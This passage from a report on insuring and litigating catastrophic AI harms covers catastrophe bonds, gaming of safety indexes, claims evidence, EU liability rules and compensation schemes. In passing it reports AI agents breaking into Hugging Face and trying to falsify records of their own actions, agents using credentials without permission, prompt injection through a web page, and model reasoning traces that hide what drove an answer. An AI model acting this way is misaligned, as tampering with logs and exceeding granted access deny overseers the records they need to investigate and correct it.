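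The rule rewards sincerity, though, and the answers are never checked against actual disasters. If all the experts sincerely make the same mistake, they can score as well as experts who are right. Honesty is also the best strategy only if a participant expects a large enough majority of the others to be honest, so Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers.

Developers have a reason to understate the risk, and the reward for honesty may be too small to outweigh it. If one of 50 respondents answers 0.01% instead of 1%, the average falls by about 0.02 percentage points. On a $10 billion layer, that lowers the expected loss by about $2 million a year, so the developer's reward for honesty would have to exceed that amount. Trout instead proposes leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The developer would then gain nothing directly by lying, and an honest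 high estimate would raise its rivals' fees. Developers could still agree to answer low together, so Trout would fine them for collusion and reward whistleblowers.

Trout would also bar participants from surveying experts shortly before the official survey, because the method works only if people predict others' answers from what they privately know. This may be the hardest condition to meet, since researchers have already published large surveys about AI risk and many experts state their estimates publicly. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds that researchers have done little to establish when expert judgment is suitable for assessing rare AI disasters and where it fails.

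### What $50 million a year can buy

Catastrophe bonds combine most of the premium in one number, the coupon, which is the yearly payment to investors as a percentage of their money. In their AI Frontiers article, Reti and Weil calculate it as

coupon = expected loss + multiple × expected loss

The multiple pays investors for uncertainty and for tying up their capital. It has usually been between 2 and 5 for catastrophe bonds, and higher for risks that are new or hard to model. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. They also assume that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. The total of $50 million would cover the coupon on about $350 million of collateral at 14%, or about $500 million at 10%.

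The largest bond would therefore hold $500 million, half of the $1 billion in damage at which SB 53, the RAISE Act and the ARCH Act begin to treat an event as a catastrophe. If the developers shared the collateral equally, each would have $70 million to $100 million of cover. That is very little compared with the roughly $131 billion Anthropic had on hand, so a developer of that size would probably buy the bond only if a law required it or if a low coupon was useful as evidence of safety.

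The capacity depends heavily on the 2%, which is a guess:

| Expected yearly loss | Coupon | Collateral that $50 million a year supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% to 7% | $714 million to $1 billion |
| 2% | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| 4% | 20% to 28% | $179 million to $250 million |

With a 2% annual expected loss, investors would lose an average of $7 million to $10 million of the bond's value each year. The other $40 million or so that developers pay would cover uncertainty and capital. Better evidence could reduce the multiple. An audit that persuaded investors to accept a multiple of 3 instead of 5 would save developers more than one that lowered the expected loss from 2% to 1.5%, because the coupon would be 8% rather than 9%.

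Investors might want even more than this, because an AI disaster would probably make AI companies' shares fall at the same time as the bond lost its principal. Hurricanes have little effect on share prices. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They also argue that if bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, that would be a sign that AI was riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. But it could equally mean that investors didn't understand the trigger.

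### Gaming the index

Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices and controls. The developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that fell as its score improved, much as companies with good credit ratings pay lower interest rates. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research could supply the evidence for the scores.

A developer will look for the cheapest way to raise its score. Suppose it has $100 million of cover and its coupon ranges from 14% with the worst score to 10% with the best, so a perfect score saves up to $4 million a year. Half the points are for written policies and safety committees, which would cost $500,000 a year, and half are for properly isolating its test systems, which would cost $30 million. The developer gains by writing the policies and leaving the test systems alone, which improves its score but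 may not change its risk.

It could also train its models on the kinds of tests the index uses, or move its riskiest work to a model the index doesn't cover. Even if no one games the index, it might give points for the wrong things. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have earned points for having a monitoring tool, but staff let the test continue after the tool raised an alert. The index would need to give points for how people respond to alerts, which an auditor could check with unannounced drills.

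The reward for good scores is also small. Reti and Weil estimate that leading developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so saving $4 million wouldn't change many decisions. A larger bond, or a regulator that used the index for licensing, would make the score matter more, but would also give developers more reason to game it.

### A yield based on beliefs

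The academics who would let developers write their own triggers have a mathematical model of how investors would price the resulting bonds. In the model, an AI system has an overall impact that can be good or bad, and investors lose everything if the impact is as bad as the trigger or worse. Investors believe that the chance of this is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ) / s))

where μ is the average impact they expect, s is how uncertain they are about it, and τ is the harmful impact at which the bond pays. Investors dislike risk and can put their money in a safe asset instead, so the bond's yield settles where both choices are equally attractive. If the safe asset returns 4% and investors are mildly averse to risk, a p of 2% gives a yield of about 7.8%, and a p of 1% gives about 5.9%.

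The model leads to two propositions:

- If investors come to expect better results from the AI system, so that μ rises, they accept a lower yield.
- If they become more certain about its impact, so that s falls, they also accept a lower yield, provided that the impact they expect is better than the trigger.

To illustrate the second proposition, suppose the trigger is 30 units below the expected impact. If s is 10, investors think the bond has a 4.7% chance of paying out. If the developer explains its system well enough to reduce s to 7.5, the chance falls to 1.8%, although the expected impact hasn't changed. The paper's conclusion is that developers would have a financial reason to disclose more.

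Every quantity in the formula except the trigger is a belief. In the model, not even the developer knows the true distribution, and only investors' perception of it affects the price. A developer can therefore lower its yield by persuading investors that its system is safer, without making it safer. The model also treats disclosure as reducing uncertainty without changing the expected impact, μ. But disclosing a serious flaw would lower μ and might make the developer pay more, so it would have a reason to disclose only good news.

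The academics expect investors to rely on auditors' ratings, because most investors can't judge an AI system themselves. If they do, the yield mostly expresses the auditor's opinion as a percentage and adds little information of its own.

### When insurance reduces the risk

In December 2025 Trout examined when buying insurance reduces harm. It does so only if the insurer prevents more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can prevent harm by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, inspecting policyholders, insisting on precautions, charging careless companies more, refusing to insure them and paying for safety research.

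Insurance can do little to improve safety if customers already punish a company for faulty products. It can do more when an accident would mainly hurt outsiders and cost more than the company could pay, and when the people in charge are overconfident or expect a government rescue. Trout finds several of these conditions at frontier AI developers, along with a race for market share and a tendency to spend too little on safety research that rivals could copy.

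Insurers don't always use the opportunity. They have sometimes charged too little in order to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout's 2024 paper describes fees for government nuclear cover that rose only with a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running its reactor more carefully.

He therefore opposes a broad insurance requirement for developers. He prefers a narrow one, limited to catastrophic risks, that would encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual and prohibit pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A single insurer covering all the main developers could afford expert inspectors and wouldn't have to undercut competitors. It could also compare developers with one another, which is easier than estimating anyone's absolute risk. An inspector who can't tell whether a developer's yearly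 risk is 0.1% or 1% may still be confident that the developer should isolate its test systems.

Inspections and policy conditions can reduce risk even if the premium is wrong, which is the best answer to the complaint that nobody can price AI catastrophes. But they don't make the premium a reliable measure of the risk. Uncertainty pushes insurers to charge more and competition pushes them to charge less, so a premium can look reasonable because two errors cancel out. If ten insurers estimate the risk of the same developer, the one with the lowest estimate will probably offer the lowest price and win the business, so the market price will reflect the most optimistic estimate.

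In the $10 billion example, $220 million of the $230 million premium pays for capital and expenses, and the other $10 million depends on a probability that decades without a disaster could not confirm. Regulators, investors and the public may still read the premium as a measurement, because it looks as exact as a car insurance premium. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific estimates is worthwhile because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. That is a good reason to publish the estimates, but a premium alone doesn't show them. An insurer could avoid much of the false confidence by publishing the probability it used, the range it considered and how much the premium would change across that range.

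## What evidence would prove or defeat a claim

A policyholder collects only if someone can show what happened. After an AI incident, that usually takes two disputes. First, victims try to show that a developer or deployer owes them money. Then the company that owes it must show that its insurer has to pay. The same logs may be evidence in both disputes, but different parties have to prove different things, so missing logs can help a company in the first and hurt it in the second.

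### Two disputes about the same deaths

Suppose that the hospital whose AI system gave wrong advice about doses has a liability policy that excludes failures of foundation models. American courts would normally divide the burden of proof like this:

| Question | Who must prove it |
|---|---|
| Did the hospital or the developer fail to take reasonable care, and did that cause the deaths? | The families |
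| Under a strict liability law such as the ARCH Act, did the model cause the deaths? | The families |
| Is the hospital's debt to the families a kind of loss that its policy covers? | The hospital |
| Does the exclusion for foundation model failures apply? | The insurer |
| Does an exception to that exclusion restore the cover? | The hospital, in most states |

The party with the burden of proof must usually show that its version of the facts is more likely than not. Many states require stronger, "clear and convincing" evidence for punitive damages, which is another obstacle to Weil's plan for deterring uninsurable risks.

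When evidence is missing, the party with the burden of proof loses. If nobody kept logs, the families may be unable to prove their case against the developer. If they win against the hospital, its insurer can't prove that the exclusion applies and has to pay. If the policy had no exclusion but covered only "failures in the policyholder's own configuration", which means nearly the same thing, the hospital would have to prove where the fault lay, and without logs it would get nothing. This rule helped Merck after NotPetya, because its insurers had to prove that the war exclusion applied.

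The first dispute often ends without answering the question in the second. If the hospital settles with the families for $40 million and admits nothing, no court has decided whether the foundation model failed. A verdict may not answer that question either, since a jury can find the hospital careless without identifying which part of the system went wrong. An insurer paying for the hospital's defence also has a conflict of interest, because evidence against the foundation model would free it from paying the damages. California and some other states let the policyholder choose its own lawyer at the insurer's expense when such a conflict arises.

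### Records of what the system did

Without good records, Trout and colleagues warn, a claims adjuster would have little to go on except the policyholder's own account. An AI system can leave six main kinds of evidence:

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked and what the system answered | Leaves out what an agent did in between |
| Tool calls, an agent's requests to other software | Which files it opened, what code it ran, what it sent | An agent with enough access can alter them |
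| Model version | Which model and filters produced the output | One product name can cover several versions |
| Configuration | The system prompt, permissions, extra training data and documents that the deployer added | The deployer can change it after the incident |
| Test results | What the company knew before the incident | The tests may not resemble what happened |
| Reasoning traces | The steps the model wrote down before it acted | They may not show the real cause |

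No single party holds all of this evidence. The deployer usually has the configuration and the tool calls, while the developer knows exactly which version was running. Some developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning and keep the full text.

Records from before the incident can matter as much as logs of the incident. Trout and colleagues want policyholders to keep test results, logs of near misses and incident response plans, so that an adjuster can compare what a company did with what it said it would do. If the hospital told its insurer that a pharmacist would check every unusually high dose, the log should show whether one did. That record may settle the claim without anyone having to explain the model's mistake.

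Logs are most persuasive when software writes them as events happen and sends them somewhere neither the agent nor the policyholder can edit them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify records of their own actions, so this precaution is necessary even if everyone at the insured company is honest.

### From the logs to a cause

In the investigation that Trout and colleagues describe, investigators first collect the records, infer what is missing and lay out the sequence of events: what the system received, what it produced, which tools it used and where it chose between courses of action. They then look for causes at three levels. System factors include training data, design and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the outside conditions and inputs that set off the failure. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observed, reasoned or acted.

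In the dosing case, the system factor might be an instruction from the hospital never to question a doctor's order. The contextual factor might be a patient record that gave a weight in pounds without stating the unit, and the cognitive error would be reading that number as kilograms. A report that stopped at "the chatbot hallucinated" would omit all three, and the insurer couldn't tell from it whether its exclusion applied.

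To separate a fault in the foundation model from the deployer's own error, investigators can run the same prompts on the bare model, without the deployer's software around it. Trout and colleagues would also have them check the deployer's extra training data for errors, review the documents that the system looked up and see whether the system prompt put undue pressure on the model. Suppose the investigators run three versions of the hospital's system 200 times each:

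| Version | Wrong doses in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| The hospital's full system | 60 |
| The same system without the instruction never to question an order | 14 |
| The bare model, given only the patient's record and the doctor's question | 10 |

The full system makes the mistake in 30% of runs and the bare model in 5%, so about 83% of the errors are due to what the hospital added, mostly that one instruction. The exclusion probably doesn't apply, and the insurer should pay. If the bare model had made the mistake in 25% of runs, only about 17% of the errors would be due to the hospital's additions, and the insurer would have a good case for refusing.

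The experiment shows which change made the difference, but not who should have prevented the error. The hospital could argue that a good model would ask about the units regardless of its instructions. A policy could avoid that argument by defining a foundation model failure as an error that the bare model reproduces at least half as often as the full system does.

The last step is to examine the organisation. Trout and colleagues would ask whether the company used the system for something it wasn't designed for, set sensible monitoring thresholds and heeded warnings from tests. They point to aviation, where investigators almost always study the decisions about maintenance, training and communication behind a technical failure. These findings matter most to the families, who may have to prove carelessness, while the bare-model test matters most to the insurer.

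Trout and colleagues accept that few claims are large enough to justify all this work, but they want the data to be available for those that are.

### What investigators may be unable to recover

A model chooses its words partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can change an answer, so a single rerun without the error proves very little. If a fault appears in a fraction q of runs, investigators need about

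3 / q

runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault that appears once in 10,000 requests would affect a hospital that makes 200,000 requests a year about 20 times, but investigators would need 30,000 runs to be fairly sure of reproducing it. That is affordable for short answers. For an agent that works for ten hours at a time, as some did in Anthropic's test incidents, it would mean 300,000 hours of running time. Restarting the agent partway through, as Anthropic did, would shorten the runs, provided that the logs contain everything it had seen by then.

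The model may also be gone before a lawsuit ends. Developers replace their models every few months and eventually stop offering the old ones, while a lawsuit can last six years. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its released models (the numbers that make up a model) for as long as the company exists. This preserves the evidence, but it doesn't give a hospital or its insurer the right to test the model, and the promise could lapse if a catastrophe destroyed the company.

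Some evidence is outside the policyholder's control. Trout and colleagues give the example of a malicious instruction on someone else's web page, which may change or disappear before anyone investigates. A log that records only the page's address would then be useless, so the agent's software should save a copy of whatever the agent reads.

Reasoning traces can be misleading evidence of why a model acted. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. If a trace in the dosing case contains "weight: 180 kg", that is good evidence of a misreading, because the number also appears in the calculation. A trace that explains a motive is weaker evidence, as the doubts about what Mythos 5 really believed illustrate.

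Investigators could in principle examine the model's internal workings to see why it acted. Trout and colleagues think this is unlikely to be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are, and using them requires deep access that developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse. For now, such evidence could strengthen a conclusion that other records support, but it shouldn't decide a large claim alone.

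### When a company would rather not know

A thorough investigation can produce the best evidence against the company that pays for it. Suppose a hospital could spend $2 million on an inquiry that would prevent $10 million of future losses, but the report would raise its chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit from 40% to 60%. The inquiry would save the hospital $8 million but add $20 million to its expected damages, so a hospital that considered only money would not investigate.

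Trout and colleagues find evidence of this behaviour in cyber insurance, where companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and suppress what investigators find. The courts have given them some reason to do so. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its customers' lawyers a security firm's report on a large data breach. After that ruling, a lawyer might well advise a company that suffers a breach not to have a written report produced.

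Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite research on the nuclear industry, including interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that detailed records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Both accounts are plausible because records help companies that were careful and hurt those that weren't. The companies with the most to learn from an investigation are therefore the least likely to order one voluntarily.

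Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that insurers require a structured report before they settle a major claim. A policyholder that wants its money should comply, but the victims' lawyers would ask for the report too. One compromise is to let them use the facts but not the investigators' conclusions. American law does something similar after plane crashes. Nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's findings about the probable cause in a lawsuit for damages, but its investigators' factual reports are usually admissible.

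### The European Union's presumptions

Legislators can also change what victims have to prove. Tran argues that the opacity of AI systems puts claimants at a persistent disadvantage, and describes a shift towards presumptions that a developer must disprove. The most important example is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the European Union's product liability rules. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

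The directive imposes strict liability. Victims must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Two sets of rules make this easier to prove. The first concerns disclosure. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form.

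The second set consists of presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- Courts presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- They presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
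- They presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point in question is likely.

The directive's preamble applies these rules to AI. A product that lacks the logging required by law has broken a safety rule, so courts should presume that it was defective. The preamble also lists machine learning as an example of complexity and states that claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

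Suppose a patient's family sues the developer of a dosing system in a European court after an overdose. The family produces a transcript that makes the claim plausible, and the court orders the developer to disclose its logs. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. An overdose is a typical result of a defective dosing system, so the court also presumes causation. The developer could still win by proving that a nurse had misread the system's correct answer.

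How much this helps claimants win will vary by country. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", but the threshold must be lower than the usual national standard, which often requires a high degree of probability. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws implementing the directive when Reed Smith published its survey in late summer.

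Germany has since enacted its new Product Liability Act, which lets courts order third parties such as software suppliers to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a family sued only the company that built the dosing system, the court could order disclosure from the frontier developer whose model the company used. But a third party may refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective. For a defendant's own trade secrets, the court can appoint an expert to examine source code or training data first, and the other side may never see them.

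The directive also keeps a defendant's liability the same when a product's defect and a third party's act both caused the damage. In the water poisoning, the families would have to show that the coding assistant was unsafe, but its maker couldn't then pay them less by blaming the attacker. A developer can't avoid liability by showing that its own later update introduced the defect. It can do so by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country removes that defence, as Finland does. The defence could matter a great deal for AI models, which often behave in ways their developers didn't expect.

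The directive doesn't cover most of the financial losses from the disasters in earlier sections. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. They can't claim for financial loss without such damage, for privacy breaches, or for discrimination. The families of the 90 people who died in the blackout could claim, but factories that lost three days' output could not, and Hugging Face could not have claimed for its breach. It is unclear whether the directive covers false advice from a chatbot, because the European Union says that an AI system is a product but that information isn't. Where the directive applies, member states can't cap damages, so a European version of Trout's capped regime for catastrophes would conflict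 with it.

These presumptions apply to claims against manufacturers and others in the supply chain, but not to insurance disputes. A developer that withheld its logs could owe damages for a defect that nobody identified. Its insurer would then have to prove that any exclusion applied without knowing what had gone wrong, unless the policy required the developer to cooperate and let the insurer refuse payment if the developer didn't.

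The United States has no equivalent for AI. A House Democrat released draft legislation in October to make it easier for victims to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Vaccine injuries and radiation cancers

Two American compensation schemes go further than the European directive and pay people without proof of fault or of a defective product. The first covers injuries from routine vaccines, and a tax on the vaccines funds it. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes two ways to qualify. An official table lists injuries for 16 types of vaccine and the period in which each must begin. If an injury matches the table, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the claimant must offer a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a suitable interval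 between vaccination and injury.

The government can defeat the presumption by proving that something else more likely than not caused the injury. HRSA, the agency that runs the scheme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that 13,310 of the 26,670 petitions decided by August 2026 led to compensation, and that the scheme has paid about $5.6 billion. The success rate has risen. Pearlman (2025), a government lawyer, counted 1,452 successes among 1,713 decisions in the 18 months to November 2025, or about 85%.

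In about 60% of awards, the government settled without concluding that the vaccine had caused the injury. For petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, only 534 of 11,050 awards came from a court decision on the merits. The scheme therefore works largely by avoiding the need to resolve the scientific question in each case. The average petition still takes two to three years, against Congress's target of 240 days, because officials review medical records, at most eight special masters decide the cases, and each award needs its own calculation.

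A separate scheme covers emergency measures such as COVID-19 vaccines and requires direct proof. According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, claimants have one year to file and must provide medical documents supporting their claim that the product directly caused a serious injury or death. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 149 eligible claims out of 8,004 decided by June 2026, which is less than 2%. The burden of proof explains only part of the gap between the two schemes, because they cover different products and many claimants never sent the required records.

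An AI fund could have a table too, but only for events with a recognisable pattern. Vaccine injuries suit a table because doctors know when the patient received the dose and have long experience of what can follow. An insulin shortage lacks such a pattern because it looks the same whether AI purchasing agents or a factory fire caused it. The table could cover cases where an AI agent used credentials without permission and the system it entered failed within an hour. The fund would presume that the agent caused the failure unless whoever opposed the payment proved another cause.

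The second scheme compensates people who developed cancer after working on American nuclear weapons. It estimates each worker's radiation dose and then calculates the probability of causation:

risk from radiation / (baseline risk + risk from radiation)

The compensation scheme for workers exposed to radiation pays if the probability of causation, another name for the attributable share, reaches 50%. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002) require officials to use the 99th percentile of the range of uncertainty instead of the best estimate. Suppose the best estimate is that radiation added 15% to a worker's baseline risk. The probability of causation is then 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%. If the 99th percentile is seven times as high, the calculation becomes 1.05 / 2.05, or 51%, and the worker gets paid. Workers in a special group who have listed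 cancers don't need an estimate.

Under this rule, greater uncertainty makes payment more likely. Giving workers that benefit of the doubt is reasonable when the government exposed them to the radiation, but the same rule would be a serious problem for AI. If the best estimate is that a model added 5% to the risk of an attack, and the upper limit is 100 times as high, the probability of causation is about 5% at the best estimate and 83% at the upper limit. Nearly every claim would therefore pass. An AI fund that wanted to favour victims could use a lower percentile, such as the 75th, or pay in proportion to the best estimate.

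### How sure to be before paying

All of these schemes choose between two errors, paying a claim that isn't covered and refusing one that is. Let P be the probability that the claim is covered. Paying has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_wrongpay, and refusing has an expected cost of P × C_wrongdenial. Paying is the cheaper choice when

P > C_wrongpay / (C_wrongpay + C_wrongdenial)

The threshold of proof is 50%, the ordinary civil standard, if a wrongful payment is as bad as a wrongful refusal, and 95% if it is 19 times as bad.

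Suppose a hospital group claims $10 million for its own losses because an AI agent may have deleted its records. If the insurer pays wrongly, it loses $10 million. If it refuses wrongly, the group loses the $10 million and another $5 million because it has to close wards for lack of cash. The insurer should therefore pay if the probability that the claim is valid is above 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%, which means paying on some evidence that would fail in an ordinary court.

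The threshold falls further if the decision is only provisional. If the group must repay a wrongful payment and the insurer expects to recover $9 million of it, paying wrongly costs $1 million. Refusing wrongly costs only the $5 million lost from the closed wards, because a court would eventually award the $10 million. The new threshold is 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%. If P is 30% on the early evidence, the insurer should pay now and keep investigating, although it should refuse if the decision were final.

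The parties have to agree on these costs before any loss, because afterwards the insurer would stress one error and the hospital group the other. They also need to specify whether P refers to each condition or to the whole claim. Suppose the policy pays only if the agent deleted the records and the hospital had kept its backups as promised, and each condition independently has a 70% chance of being true. A panel that judged the conditions separately would find each more likely than not, and pay. But the chance that both are true is 49%, so a panel that applied the same standard to the whole claim would refuse.

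### Evidence clauses

A contract that relies on logs has to require someone to keep them. It should list the six kinds of record, require the keeper to freeze them as soon as anyone reports an incident, and give investigators the right to test the model version involved. Under the European directive, victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and they can normally bring claims up to ten years after the product reached the market. It is therefore sensible to keep records of serious incidents for ten years, though ordinary logs could be deleted much sooner. Many of the records will contain patients' details or trade secrets, so an independent custodian could hold encrypted copies and release them only to the investigators.

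The contract also needs a penalty for missing records. Under an adverse inference clause, if a party can't produce a record it promised to keep, the decision-makers assume that the record would have helped the other side. American federal courts draw this inference from lost electronic data only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A contract can drop that condition, since intent is hard to prove. But it should penalize only the party that controlled the record, so that a hospital doesn't lose its cover because a developer deleted a record.

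Adverse inference can harm victims when it is applied to a catastrophe bond. If a developer sponsors the bond and then loses its logs, an inference against the developer would be that the trigger wasn't met. The investors would keep their money, and the victims would lose the payout because of the developer's failure. It would be better for the bond to pay the victims and let the investors recover the money from the developer if they can show that the missing logs affected the result.

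Deadlines keep either side from winning by delay. The policyholder might have three days to freeze its records and 30 to deliver them. The insurer would then have 30 days to make a provisional decision. British construction contracts have long used a similar process. An adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide a payment dispute, and the loser must comply straight away but can still take the case to court or arbitration.

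Provisional payment also needs a rule about who repays. In liability insurance, the policyholder should repay, never the victims, who may already have spent the money on medical care. If the hospital's insurer pays the families and later proves that the exclusion applied, it can recover the payment from the hospital, which owed the families the money anyway. The insurer bears the risk that the hospital can't repay, but can limit that risk by paying in stages or asking for a bank guarantee. The insurer's right to challenge the payment should expire, perhaps after two years except in cases of fraud, so that the hospital doesn't have to hold the money in reserve indefinitely.
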